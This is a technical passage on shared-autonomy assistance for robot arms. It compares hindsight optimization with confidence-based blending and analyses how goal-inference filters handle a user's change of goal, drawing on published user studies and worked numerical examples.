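Q(b, u, a) = E_g[Q_g(x, u, a)] = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

Q_g(x, u, a) is the cost of taking action a now, in state x with user input u, and then acting as well as possible for the known goal g. Computing each Q_g is an ordinary planning problem with nothing hidden. The program averages the Q_g values, weighting each by the probability it assigns to goal g, and picks the action with the lowest average. Researchers also call this approximation QMDP.

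Hindsight optimization never acts to gather information. Suppose a small move towards the cup would make the man push back if he wanted the plate. For a planner that solved the full POMDP, his reaction could be worth the detour. Hindsight optimization assumes the goal is about to become known anyway, so it treats the detour as wasted movement. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage. They expect the user to provide input continuously, so the robot gets information without having to look for it, and they think people would find a robot that kept testing them frustrating. The argument is weaker when the user pauses to change control modes, and just after a goal switch, when the program may assign nearly all the probability to the wrong goal and still give no value to checking.

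An earlier system by Hauser, which Javdani and colleagues discuss, also plans for the whole belief but makes the opposite assumption, that no further information will arrive during the plan. A strategy that ignores future inputs can't do better than one that uses them, so this approach overestimates the cost, whereas hindsight optimization underestimates it. Hauser's system compensates by replanning after a while with an updated belief. It also measures cost as squared distance, so when two goals are equally likely, the lowest-cost place to stop is halfway between them.

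### From expected cost to a push on the arm

Javdani and colleagues simplify further to make the rule fast enough. They calculate each Q_g as if the user will stop steering and the robot will finish alone. The program then doesn't have to predict the user's future inputs, and errors in the user model do less damage, though the assumption sounds odd for shared autonomy. They also add a penalty for departing from the user's command, equal to the squared difference between that command and the robot's action. The program follows the slope of the expected cost instead of searching for its exact minimum.

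With these choices the rule reduces to something quite simple. Far from every goal, the cost of reaching a goal is proportional to its distance, so its slope always has the same size and points straight away from the goal. Balancing that slope against the penalty for departing from the user's command gives

executed command = u + k × Σ b(g) × e_g

where e_g is an arrow of length 1 from the hand towards goal g, and k sets the strength of the help. Each goal pulls on the hand in proportion to its probability, and the program adds the sum of the pulls to what the user asked for.

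The table applies both rules to two hand positions. In the first, the hand is midway between the cup on the left and the plate on the right. In the second, both objects are ahead of the hand, one 45° to each side. The blend uses Jain and Argall's ramp.

| Hand position | Belief in the cup | Predict-then-blend | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the goals | 50% | no help | no pull |
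| Midway between the goals | 80% | α = 0.35, towards the cup | 0.60k to the left |
| Both goals ahead | 50% | no help | 0.71k forward |
| Both goals ahead | 80% | α = 0.35, towards the cup | 0.71k forward and 0.42k to the left |

Midway between the goals, the rules are similar. The pulls toward the goals oppose each other, leaving a net pull proportional to the program's confidence, and Javdani and colleagues note that this can be read as a confidence-based blend. When both goals are ahead and equally likely, the sideways pulls cancel but the forward pulls add up, so the robot can do useful work even with no idea which object the user wants.

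If the user lets go of the joystick at that point, the hand keeps moving forward by itself until it reaches the line between the cup and the plate. It stops there because moving either way along the line would gain as much for one goal as it would lose for the other. The rule therefore makes all the movement that helps with both goals and leaves the rest to the user.

Acting on the whole belief can also pull the hand away from the most likely goal. Suppose the robot gives a 40% probability to a cup on the left and 20% to each of three jars close together on the right. The pulls to the right add up to 60%, so the robot moves right with a net pull of 0.2k. Jain and Argall's confidence here is 40% − 20% = 20%, and their robot would give no help. Going right has the lower expected cost, but a user who wants the cup will see the arm drift towards the jars.

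### The same rules through a goal switch

In the two-goal example, the user pursues A for 20 steps and then switches to B, and each input changes the log-odds by 0.5. The next table shows the help after the switch when the hand stays roughly midway between A and B. The letter gives the direction of the help. The number is α for the blend and the pull as a share of k for hindsight optimization, so the two methods' numbers can't be compared.

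| Inputs since the switch | Blend, fixed-goal filter | Blend, Δ = 0.1 | Hindsight, fixed-goal filter | Hindsight, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 A | 0.49 A | 1.00 A | 0.72 A |
| 1 | 0.70 A | 0.10 A | 1.00 A | 0.38 A |
| 2 | 0.70 A | none | 1.00 A | 0.07 A |
| 3 | 0.70 A | none | 1.00 A | 0.19 B |
| 4 | 0.70 A | 0.10 B | 1.00 A | 0.39 B |
| 7 | 0.70 A | 0.40 B | 1.00 A | 0.65 B |
| 15 | 0.64 A | 0.49 B | 0.85 A | 0.72 B |
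| 18 | 0.19 A | 0.49 B | 0.46 A | 0.72 B |
| 20 | none | 0.49 B | none | 0.72 B |
| 22 | 0.19 B | 0.49 B | 0.46 B | 0.72 B |
| 26 | 0.70 B | 0.49 B | 0.90 B | 0.72 B |

With the blend, confidence in A falls and α shrinks as evidence for B builds up, and the user steers alone for two or three inputs. The help returns when confidence in B passes 30%. Hindsight optimization has no such gap, because it pulls towards A, more and more weakly, until the belief reaches 50%, and towards B from the next input on. It works against the user for slightly longer than the blend does and starts helping slightly sooner. These differences amount to an input or two, whereas changing the filter moves the turning point from the third input to the twenty-first.

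How much the resistance matters depends on the relative strength of the user's and robot's commands. The blend scales the user's command down, so at α = 0.70 a full push towards B moves the hand towards A. With the fixed-goal filter and equal commanded speeds, the hand keeps moving towards A for 16 inputs. Hindsight optimization adds assistance to the user's full command. If k is smaller than the user's top speed, a full push towards B always moves the hand towards B, though more slowly than it would without help. If the user can only push weakly, the hand may still move towards A.

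When both goals are ahead, part of the help stays useful after the user switches from A to B. The forward pull is the same whatever the belief and is right for both goals, so only the sideways pull has to reverse. A blend towards A also pulls forward, but that pull disappears when confidence drops, even though it would still help the user.

The cost that Javdani and colleagues chose also makes it easier for the user to switch goals right beside the old one. Its penalty falls off within a zone around each target, so the cup's pull weakens as the hand approaches, while the distant plate keeps pulling at full strength. At a fifth of the distance from the cup to the edge of its zone, the cup's pull has a fifth of its usual strength. The two pulls balance there when the belief in the cup is 83%, and the arm starts to help with the plate as soon as the belief drops below that, long before the plate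 becomes the likelier goal. The weaker pull also means that when the belief in the cup is 80%, the arm won't quite bring the hand to the cup without the user's help.

A user who wants a different grasp of the same object gets less support. The program treats a push towards any grasp as evidence for that object, but it assists towards whichever grasp is easiest to reach from the arm's current position. Someone who has decided to take the cup by its far side has to steer against assistance towards the near side until the far grasp becomes easier to reach, even though the program has identified the right object.

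### The filter keeps its fixed goal

Hindsight optimization handles uncertain goals well, but it only chooses the action and does not itself track a changing goal. Javdani and colleagues pair it with the fixed-goal filter, the integrator that Aronson and Short analysed, so the delay after a goal change still grows with the time spent on the old goal, however well the program uses the belief. In the table, hindsight optimization with this filter pulls in the wrong direction for 19 inputs.

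A designer can replace the filter and keep the rule for choosing actions, since the rule accepts any set of probabilities. That repairs the belief about the present, but each Q_g still assumes that the goal will stay the same from now on. A fully consistent version would let the goal change in the planning as well:

Q_g(x, u, a) = C_g(x, u, a) + Σ P(next goal = g′ | g) × V_g′(x′)

Here C_g is the cost of the next step, V_g′ is the cost of continuing from the new position x′ with goal g′, and the sum covers every goal the user might have by then. Assuming the user keeps each goal for ten seconds on average, they change goal during a two-second reach about 18% of the time, so the correction would usually be modest. It would make the robot slightly prefer routes that stay close to the other goals.

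Even this version would plan as though it could detect every future switch as soon as it happened, because hindsight optimization assumes that the goal is visible from the next step onwards. It therefore ignores the detection delay and does not penalize a strong commitment for being slow to undo. Separate limits on α or k are needed to restrain such commitments.

### Grasping and feeding

Javdani and colleagues first compared the two rules, hindsight optimization and blending, in 2015 with ten people experienced in robotics. Each person used two joysticks, one for horizontal movement and one for height, to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each rule. Both rules used the same method to infer the goal. With hindsight optimization, participants were significantly faster (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less input (p = 0.021). The advantage was larger in the trials that took longest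 with blending.

Some of that advantage may come from the particular blend, which followed the older distance rule and so gave no help until the hand came within a set distance of an object. A ramp based on the belief, such as Jain and Argall's, could have started helping earlier, once the inputs favoured one object.

The participants did not prefer the faster method, hindsight optimization. When asked how much they would like to use each system, they rated the blend 4.9 out of 7 on average and hindsight optimization 4.1. On a direct comparison, where 1 meant the blend, 7 meant hindsight optimization and 4 meant no preference, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, but the researchers had expected participants to prefer hindsight optimization. Participants recognized that they were faster with it but still felt more in control with the blend. One disliked the sense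 that the robot had a mind of its own, and another had begun to slightly prefer hindsight optimization after learning how it behaved.

The 2023 paper *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* lists lower comfort as a drawback of methods that shape the robot's whole action instead of blending two commands. It cites Javdani and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

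The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the moving and steered only to correct it. One of them did not steer along one axis in any of the three trials, because the robot was already moving towards all three objects in that direction. People who preferred the blend often steered against the robot, sometimes even when it was moving correctly towards their goal but by a different route from theirs.

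Both habits affect how the program detects a goal switch, although no user switched goals in this experiment. A user who leaves the work to the robot gives the filter few inputs, so the program has less evidence for its belief and will detect a change only when the user starts correcting the robot. A user who dislikes the robot's route gives the filter many inputs, some of which look like evidence for another goal.

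In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment with 23 people, the cautious blend gave no help for 69% of the time, because the program's confidence in each of the three bites was too low. It began to help after 29.4 seconds on average, whereas people using hindsight optimization finished the whole trial in an average of 18.5 seconds.

This is the best evidence for acting on the whole belief, but it comes from a task where the goals are close together and stay fixed. Lowering the blend's threshold would have made it help sooner, but would also have led to more help towards the wrong bite. Waiting would also have some value if people changed their minds, since a robot that hasn't started helping can't pull towards the old goal. A robot minimizing expected cost would already have been helping, though most of that help would also have served the new goal because the bites were so close together.

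### Wrapping gifts

Javdani and colleagues came closest to testing a changing goal in their gift-wrapping experiment, for which they recruited 28 people. The person tied the ribbons and the robot stamped the boxes, so there was no joystick or shared arm. The robot had to infer which box the person was going for to stay out of the way, and the person went for a new one several times in each trial.

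With hindsight optimization, the robot kept monitoring the person and revised its action as its belief changed. The researchers compared it with a robot that committed to one prediction. The monitoring robot was never in collision with the person, while the committed robot was in collision 0.44% of the time. But the task took longer with the monitoring robot, at 65.9 seconds compared with 60.6 seconds.

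0.44% of a minute is about a quarter of a second, and avoiding it took more than five extra seconds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard the robot would hit someone. The extra time is plausible for a robot that changes course whenever the person seems to want its box. A robot that commits to a box loses no time changing course, and most of its predictions presumably cause no conflict.

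The result supports continual updating for safety, but it doesn't test the hard part of a goal switch, which is recognising that a person has abandoned an unfinished goal. Most changes in this task came when a finished box dropped off the list of goals, which made the robot's old belief much less likely to mislead it. A person who gives up on a half-tied ribbon offers no such signal. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because a wrong belief in gift wrapping puts the robot in the person's way, whereas on a shared arm it in effect moves the person's own hand towards the wrong object.

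### Learning how much to help

More recent work keeps the blend and tries to choose α better. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, a system in which a neural network sets α from the arm's state, nearby constraints such as obstacles, and the probabilities of all the goals. BRACE learns by trial and error with simulated users. The results of the robot's actions also adjust the parameters of the goal inference, so that the belief becomes more useful for deciding how much to help.

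A program can lower its expected loss by using its whole belief to set the weight α, instead of only the most likely goal. Suppose the best α is 0.2 for reaching a large glass and 0.8 for reaching a small pill bottle, which needs precision, and the loss is the squared distance from the best α. If the program assigns a 60% probability to the glass and 40% to the bottle, using the best α for the glass gives an expected loss of 0.144. The expected loss is lowest at α = 0.44, where it is 0.086. The saving is the square of the difference between the two values of α, 0.24² = 0.058. Farhadi and colleagues prove a similar quadratic formula and present it as the advantage over programs that pick one goal. As printed, however, the formula compares the best α under uncertainty with the best α for the true goal. In the example, that gives 0.086, which is the loss that remains because the program doesn't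 know the goal.

They also present a theorem that the best α falls as the belief becomes more uncertain. This matches the intuition behind Jain and Argall's ramp, but the theorem's stated assumptions don't guarantee it. In the example, moving from even odds to certainty about the glass lowers the best α from 0.5 to 0.2, so the program should help less as it becomes more certain. When both goals are ahead and the robot's command is to go forward, uncertainty is no reason to help less. A ramp that depends only on confidence can't distinguish these cases.

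In tests that included people steering a cursor and a robot arm picking up objects, BRACE had a 6.3% higher success rate and 41% better path efficiency than earlier learned methods. When the goal was highly uncertain, tasks took 23% less time than with programs that infer the goal and set the help in separate stages. These gains come from using the belief better, but the belief still comes from a filter that assumes the goal is fixed. After a goal switch, the network therefore receives a confident belief in the old goal and has learned to act on it.

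## What a late detection costs the user

Until the program detects a goal switch, the user steers against the robot's help. How much this hinders the user depends on how long the delay lasts and how strong the help is. We can calculate both effects together in the two-goal example.

### How far the hand goes the wrong way

Suppose goals A and B lie in opposite directions from the hand, and the user and the robot command the same full speed. While the robot still helps with A and the user already pushes towards B, the blend moves the hand towards B at

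net speed = (1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α

as a share of full speed. If α is above 0.5, the net speed is negative and the hand moves towards A. Once the robot helps with B, the two commands agree and the hand moves at full speed whatever α is.

The table below uses Jain and Argall's ramp, with its maximum α of 0.7, and the same user as before, who pursues A for 20 steps and then B. Each input changes the log-odds by 0.5. We assume that he holds the joystick fully over, that the program updates its belief before each movement, and that the hand doesn't reach either goal in the meantime. The numbers show the hand's position relative to where it was when he switched goals, in steps of full-speed travel. Positive numbers are towards B.

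| Inputs since the switch | Fixed-goal | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | −2.0 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | −4.0 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| 16 | −6.0 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| 20 | −3.1 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| 24 | 0.9 | 19.6 | 23.8 |

With the fixed-goal filter, α stays at 0.7 for 14 inputs, and the hand moves away from B at 40% of full speed. It turns round after input 16 and passes its starting point only on input 24. Without assistance, the user would have covered 24 steps by then, so the assistance has put him 23 steps behind. With Δ = 0.1, the first input lowers α to 0.10, the hand moves towards B from the start, and he loses a fifth of a step.

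The fixed-goal filter's loss grows with the time spent on A, because each extra step on A adds one more input at α = 0.7, which sets the user back 1.4 steps of travel. A user who changes his mind after ten seconds loses nearly 14 seconds, unless the hand reaches the old goal first.

The faster filter corrects poor aim less before the switch, when its belief in A never gets above 86% and α never gets above about 0.49. The table doesn't show this drawback, because two equal commands in the same direction give the same speed at any α. If the user pushes 30° to one side of A and the robot's command points straight at it, the hand moves 9° off course at α = 0.7 and 15° off course at α = 0.49. The filter with Δ = 0.01 looks like the best compromise here, because it reaches the full α of 0.7 before the switch and loses 4.4 steps after it.

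A real arm can perform worse than this calculation suggests. In Jain and Argall's system, the robot's command comes from a potential field in which the chosen goal attracts the hand and all the other goals repel it. If the user switches from the cup to the plate and the robot doesn't detect the change, the field pulls the hand towards the cup and pushes it away from the plate.

### Trapped at the wrong object

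The robot in the example eventually stops assisting toward the old goal, because each of the user's inputs lowers that goal's log-odds by the same amount. He can't speed this up by pushing harder, because his joystick is already at its stop and an observation model based on the cosine uses only the direction of a push. If something else keeps raising the old goal's probability, the robot may never stop assisting toward it.

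A likelihood that depends on distance can make a goal more probable even while the user pushes away from it. Suppose the likelihood of a goal falls with its distance from the hand as exp(−κ × distance), and the hand is at the cup, with the plate a distance D away. Each update then adds κD to the log-odds of the cup, while the user's push subtracts 0.5. If κD is more than 0.5, the cup becomes more probable, and with a fixed-goal filter and a maximum α of 0.7, the hand stays at the cup. The switching filter with Δ = 0.1 can be just as wrong about the goal, but if κD is 1, for example, its ceiling keeps α at 0.49 and the hand moves away from the cup at 2% of full speed.

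Computer searches have found another failure, in the published code for hindsight optimization. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) simulated a user steering an arm to one of two bottles and searched for bottle positions and steering errors that made the task take as long as possible, up to a limit of ten seconds. They used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps a grid of cases sorted by the distance between the bottles and by how far the user strays from a straight line. Each cell holds the slowest case found so far. An ordinary optimizer would return only one worst case, probably a user who always pushes the wrong way. MAP-Elites repeatedly picks a stored case, changes it slightly, simulates it, and keeps the result if it fills an empty cell or is slower than the case already there. After 10,000 simulations,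 which took about 20 minutes, it had filled 63% of the cells, compared with 48% for random sampling.

Some failures were predictable, such as the robot going to the wrong bottle because the user steered badly. Others happened even when the user steered almost perfectly. If one bottle stood close behind the other and the user wanted the far one, the robot stopped at the near one and stayed there while the user kept steering towards the far one.

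Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The first is the cost function, which falls towards zero near each object. This makes the cost for the near bottle much lower than for the far one, so the robot's belief concentrates on the near bottle. The same fall in cost also weakens the pull towards the near bottle, which by itself would help the user leave. The second cause is the size of the inputs. The simulated user pushed in proportion to the distance to the next point on the path, so pushes close to a point were small and the robot's own motion cancelled them. When the researchers removed the fall in cost, the robot reached the right bottle. A push at maximum strength also freed the robot, so they conclude that a real user could always get away, but would have to "fight" the robot to do it. A user with a weak grip may not be able to push that hard.

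No user changed goals in these simulations, but the failures are still relevant to goal switches. If a user switches goals when the hand is beside the cup, the same situation arises, in which the hand is next to one object and the program assigns that object a high probability, but the user wants another. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest assigning some probability to a change of mind, and making the size of the zone in which the cost decreases depend on the distance between the objects. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm controlled with a joystick.

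*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) uses the same teleoperation task and also searches for cases in which the robot is slow to reach the correct goal. An obvious extension could be to vary when the user switches goals. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) argues for searching by computer because user studies can miss failures. For example, a robot may carry a pot reliably throughout a study and then drop it, full of boiling water, in a home where the stove is further from the sink.

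### Steering a point that nobody can see

The user has the least control when the robot executes only its own command, chosen to minimize expected cost, and the joystick only updates the robot's belief about the goal. Aronson and Short show that this kind of help draws the hand into the convex hull of the goals, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all of them. The hull is a line segment for two goals and a triangle for three.

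Suppose the hand is outside the convex hull of the goals, and c is the hull's nearest point. Every goal is then at least as far from the hand as c is, measured along the direction from the hand to c. Each goal's pull therefore has a component towards c, and so does any weighted sum of the pulls, whatever the belief. The user can change the weights but can't make the hand move away from the hull. With only a cup and a plate on the list, he can't send the hand to a napkin off to one side or take a wide path around a glass.

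Inside the hull, the hand heads for a point that depends on the belief. If cost grows with squared distance, this point is the average of the goals' positions, weighted by their probabilities:

set point = Σ b(g) × position of g

Aronson and Short compare the arrangement to cruise control, where the driver adjusts a target speed and the car approaches it. The arm's user adjusts a target position but can't see it, and has to infer it from how the arm moves.

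In the two-goal example with the fixed-goal filter, the set point is practically at A when the user switches. His first ten inputs move it by less than 1% of the distance to B. Between the fourteenth and the twenty-sixth, it covers 90% of that distance. The joystick seems unresponsive to him at first and then far too sensitive. With Δ = 0.1, the set point responds from the first input, but the belief never exceeds 86%, so the set point never gets closer to either goal than 14% of the distance between them. If the cup and the plate are 40 cm apart, the hand stops nearly 6 cm short of whichever one he wants. A designer who pairs a fast filter with this cost function therefore needs some other way to finish the reach.

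### When no input leads to the other goal

The user can also lose the joystick input needed to switch goals. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, by Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, studies a system in which a neural network, the decoder, turns a joystick input into a movement of the whole arm, based on the arm's position and the robot's belief about the goal. While the robot is unsure of the goal, left and right choose between two cups. Once it is confident, left and right adjust the grasp from the top of the cup to its side. One joystick axis can therefore control both without the user changing modes, but after choosing the first cup, the user may no longer have an input for the other.

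The robot adds a pull towards each goal in proportion to its probability and distance. With equal weight on the user's and the robot's commands, Jeon and colleagues prove that the hand gets closer to a goal g* whenever

b(g*) × e > σ_h + (1 − b(g*)) × σ_r

Here e is the hand's distance from g*, σ_h is the largest movement the user's input can produce, and σ_r is the distance to the furthest of the other goals. The hand therefore ends up within a certain radius of the most likely goal. If σ_h is 5 cm and the other cup is 40 cm away, that radius is about 16 cm when the belief in the most likely goal is 80% and 7 cm when it is 95%. The radius shrinks to σ_h as the belief approaches certainty.

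This inequality guarantees that a user who wants g* will arrive near it, but it also limits how far a user who has changed his mind can get from g*. If the robot is certain that he wants the first cup, he can move away from it only as far as his own commands can overcome the robot's pull towards it. If the decoder also turns every input into a change of grasp, he can't push towards the second cup at all. He can't correct the robot's belief either, because the program infers his goal from the decoded movements, none of which points to the second cup.

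Jeon and colleagues' remedy is to change how they train the decoder. For each position and belief, they score how well the available inputs move the arm towards each goal, and turn the scores into shares p(g) that add up to one. The decoder then learns to minimize

‖error‖² + λ × Σ p(g) log p(g)

The first term is the difference between the decoded movements and those that people demonstrated. The second is the negative of the entropy of p. With two goals, it is zero if every input leads to the same cup and −0.69 if the inputs lead to both cups equally, so the training rewards a decoder that always lets the user switch to the other cup. The constant λ sets the strength of this reward. The reward presumably reduces precision somewhat, since an input that leads away from the cup can't also adjust the grasp.

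In the tests, simulated users moved towards one of two cups for 3, 6 or 9 steps, then wanted the other and steered almost perfectly from then on. With the ordinary decoder, the later users changed goals, the less able they were to move away from the first cup. With the entropy term, they could still change goals. Some of the tests used a real arm, but all the users were simulated.

Ten people later used the system to eat with a fork. In one task they moved a marshmallow through icing and then rice, so they switched goals, but in a planned order. The study also didn't compare decoders trained with and without the entropy term. We therefore still don't know whether someone who changes their mind halfway would manage to steer away from the first goal, using a joystick whose effect changes as they move it.

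### How people respond

A simulated user keeps pushing in the right direction for as long as it takes, but people vary their effort. In pilot tests, Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that inputs spiked when users wanted to correct the robot and fell once it took over. In a comparison by Fu and colleagues, participants complained that one system, which blends the user's commands with those of a large pretrained robot model, "often resisted their inputs", even though they had told it their goal aloud. Stating a goal correctly therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot's movements will agree with the user's.

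Help can also make people feel less in control even when it is correct. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people steer a robot arm to a single object whose position the program already had. They varied α from 0 to 1 and asked participants, among other things, whether the arm had moved as if it was obeying their will. Ratings fell as the robot contributed more. Participants tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer path (r = 0.52), but in a few trials with high α, they gave above-neutral ratings even though the path was nearly direct.

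Collier and colleagues propose a running measure of lost control, the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement. In the two-goal example, this angle is 180° for 16 consecutive inputs with the fixed-goal filter and zero throughout with Δ = 0.1. Their own robot would make the reversal more abrupt, because it takes only the direction from the blend and takes the speed from the joystick. At α = 0.7, the hand would move backwards at full speed instead of at 40%, though it would stop as soon as the user let go of the joystick.

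People also learn how the assistance behaves and change their steering to suit it. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, first studied this with a computer game in which 24 people used the arrow keys to steer a fast, spiked ball into drifting bubbles. Each person played with no help, with an equal blend of their own steering and the program's, and with the program in full control. Under full control, the keys affected only the program's estimate of which bubble the player wanted. Scores rose sharply with each increase in help.

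With the equal blend, many players stopped aiming precisely. They steered towards a cluster of bubbles and let the program do the rest. With the program in full control, ten of the 24 players said they pressed keys more or less at random, and eight said they did very little. One wrote, "I realized that I was not in control." The recorded key presses matched these accounts, as players changed direction less often when the program helped more.

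This habit was harmless in the game because every bubble was worth the same. On a robot arm, it would leave the program with little evidence that the user had switched goals.

Aronson and Short's second experiment comes closest to testing how people perform when the program's belief about their goal stays wrong. Passers-by used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets, while the program helped them towards three arbitrary points around the cups. The cups were not among the program's possible goals, so no steering by the user could correct its belief. When the user's and program's commands were blended equally, 30 people succeeded in 35% of their first 120 attempts, and a successful attempt took about 30 seconds.

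The 16 people who did worst then continued at α = 0.2 with the robot at half speed. They succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts, in under 11 seconds on average. This is encouraging for gentle help, but part of the improvement must come from the slower speed and extra practice. Five of the best performers moved to α = 0.8 at a higher speed and still succeeded half the time.

Several participants said they managed it by looking for a place where the pulls balanced, letting the arm settle above a cup, and then lowering it with small corrections. Such places existed because the cups stood inside the convex hull of the three false goals, which is the triangle they formed. If the cups had stood outside it, the pulls could not have balanced there, and holding the arm in place would have taken constant effort. Other participants first moved the joystick about to see how the arm responded. A program that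 treats every input as a step towards a goal would wrongly count those movements as evidence of the user's goal.

People can overcome wrong help in a simple task, and they get better at it with practice. But they improve by learning the faults of a particular program, and that skill may no longer help if a designer later changes the filter. Most participants were also students without a reported disability, and they steered in only two dimensions until the arm descended.

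### Four remedies and their prices

Better filters shorten the delay, but no filter removes it, so designers have also tried to make it less harmful. The simplest way is to cap α at a low value. If α always stays below 0.5 and both commands have the same speed, a full push moves the hand in the user's direction. The next table applies a cap to the two-goal example by scaling down the whole ramp. It gives the steps lost after the switch and the error that remains before the switch if the user's aim is 30° off.

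| Filter and maximum α | Steps lost after the switch | Remaining error in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal, 0.7 | 23.1 | 9° |
| Fixed-goal, 0.3 | 9.9 | 21° |
| Fixed-goal, 0.1 | 3.3 | 27° |
| Δ = 0.01, 0.7 | 4.4 | 9° |
| Δ = 0.1, 0.7 | 0.2 | 15° |

Fu and colleagues chose a ceiling of 0.1 so that the user could always override the robot. With this ceiling, even the fixed-goal filter does almost no harm, but the help barely corrects the user's aim. A switching filter with Δ = 0.01 keeps the loss nearly as small and corrects most of the error.

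Users are unlikely to adjust α in the middle of a reach when the robot misses a change of mind, although letting them set it seems fairer than imposing a ceiling. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for α. Participants did not touch it during the movement in two thirds of 192 trials, and they changed α noticeably in only 16%. In more than half of the trials, α stayed around 0.5, the starting value. A dial may still help people choose a level they like.

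Another remedy is to release control when no goal fits the user's input. Fu and colleagues' program stops helping if the input points away from what the robot would do for every goal on its list. This protects a user who wants something unlisted, but it doesn't help the man who turns from the cup to the plate. His input fits the plate, so the program keeps helping, even though its belief may still favour the cup.

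A stricter rule would stop the help whenever the user pushes against the goal the robot is serving. In the two-goal example, this would remove the whole loss, even with the fixed-goal filter. But people also push against correct help to get round an obstacle or take a route they prefer, and every slip of the hand would interrupt the help too, most often for someone with a tremor.

The program can also ask for confirmation before it acts. A wrong belief then results in a question instead of a movement in the wrong direction. One of the systems that Fu and colleagues tested, CASPER, predicts a goal, waits for the user to confirm it and then carries out the whole action alone. Participants complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal", and they had to reject its suggestions until the right one came up. Even with confirmation, a user who changes his mind while the robot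 is acting still has to stop it.

Finally, the robot can display the goal it has inferred. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with 25 people who put groceries on shelves and sorted rubbish for recycling. They varied the feedback but kept the assistance the same. A screen either drew a box around the most likely object or showed every object with its probability, and a voice gave the same information in short or long form. With feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the user's more closely and people made fewer corrections.

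Showing the robot's whole belief about the user's goal wasn't reliably better than showing only the most likely goal. In the simpler shelving task, 52% of participants liked the full display best and 24% liked the single box best. In the more cluttered sorting task, 48% liked the single box best and 16% the full display. A user steering among many objects probably has little attention left for changing percentages.

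A display doesn't shorten the delay by itself. A user who sees the box around the cup still has to cancel the old belief with his joystick, which still takes 21 inputs with the fixed-goal filter. But the display shows him why the arm resists, which may keep him from trying random movements that make his goal even harder to infer. The short spoken version announced only changes in the prediction, so a user whose switch the robot had missed would hear nothing, whereas a box around the wrong object stays in view. The participants worked through set tasks, so the study didn't test sudden changes of mind. Farhadi and colleagues credit a display of the goal and the level of help for some of their users' good opinion of BRACE, but BRACE changes several things at once and they didn't test the display separately, so its effect is hard to judge.

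Chen and colleagues use forces from the arm to let the user feel which goal the program has inferred. When the program's confidence is low, the arm resists movement in every direction, but least towards the inferred goal. When its confidence is high, the arm actively draws the user's movement towards that goal. Tasks took less time, and ten of the 12 participants preferred this system. After the program misses a change of goal, however, it typically has high confidence in the wrong goal, so the arm would draw the user back towards the old one. The user could feel what the robot had inferred, but would have to work against the arm.

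### The case for strong help

The safest of these remedies all move work back to the user, and many people use an assistive arm because they can't do that work easily. For example, a user whose joystick is in a mode for moving the hand forward and sideways commands no rotation, so a blend turns the hand at α times the robot's speed. A turn that takes the robot two seconds takes about three at α = 0.7 and 20 at α = 0.1. At 20 seconds, the user will probably change modes and turn the hand himself. A low ceiling on α can therefore bring back the mode switching that the assistance was supposed to remove.

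Fu and colleagues' results fit this. With their ceiling of 0.1, people steered for less time than without help but took about as long to finish. When Jeon and colleagues had simulated users steer a real arm, removing the help made a nearly perfect user 30% slower and a less accurate one 45% slower. People with the least control over a joystick therefore seem to have the most to gain from help, but they may also have the most trouble resisting it when it is wrong.

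Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm either manually or with full autonomy. Autonomy took much less effort, but the manual group was more satisfied on average. This is evidence against assuming that users want as much help as possible. It doesn't show that they want only a little help, because the study compared only full autonomy with manual control.

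A designer could give different parts of the movement different values of α, as Collier and colleagues also mention. Strong help with rotation and gentle help with position would let the user move the hand where he wants while the robot turns it. If the robot missed his switch from the cup to the plate, he could still reach the plate, but the hand would arrive at an angle meant for the cup, which would be a nuisance.

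The benefit of strong help also depends on the filter used with it. Suppose strong help saves five steps on every reach. With the fixed-goal filter, a change of mind loses 23 steps in the example, so strong help saves steps overall only if the user changes his mind in fewer than about 22% of reaches. With Δ = 0.01 the loss is 4.4 steps, so he would still save a little even if he changed his mind every time. This leaves out the harm from false switches, which a switching filter makes more often than a fixed-goal filter, and any value he places on feeling in control. But lowering α is an inefficient way to make up for a filter that ignores goal changes, because the user gets less help on every reach, even when he doesn't change his mind.

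## When the new goal is not on the robot's list

A switching filter can shift probability from the cup to the plate within a few inputs. If the man turns to an unlisted napkin, the filter can't assign it any probability, because the probabilities of the cup and the plate must still add up to one.

### Certainty about the wrong object

In the layout used earlier, the cup is 45° to the left of straight ahead and the plate is 45° to the right. The observation model again uses the cosine of the angle between a push and the direction of each goal, with β = 1. The man can now push in any direction, and he always pushes straight at what he wants. The table gives the belief in the cup after five pushes, for a fixed-goal filter that starts at even odds. The calculation ignores the change in the hand's position.

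| What he wants | Cosine with cup | Cosine with plate | Belief in the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup | 1.00 | 0.00 | 99.3% |
| An unlisted object 90° to the left | 0.71 | −0.71 | 99.9% |
| An unlisted object 145° to the left | −0.17 | −0.98 | 98.3% |
| An unlisted object straight behind | −0.71 | −0.71 | 50% |

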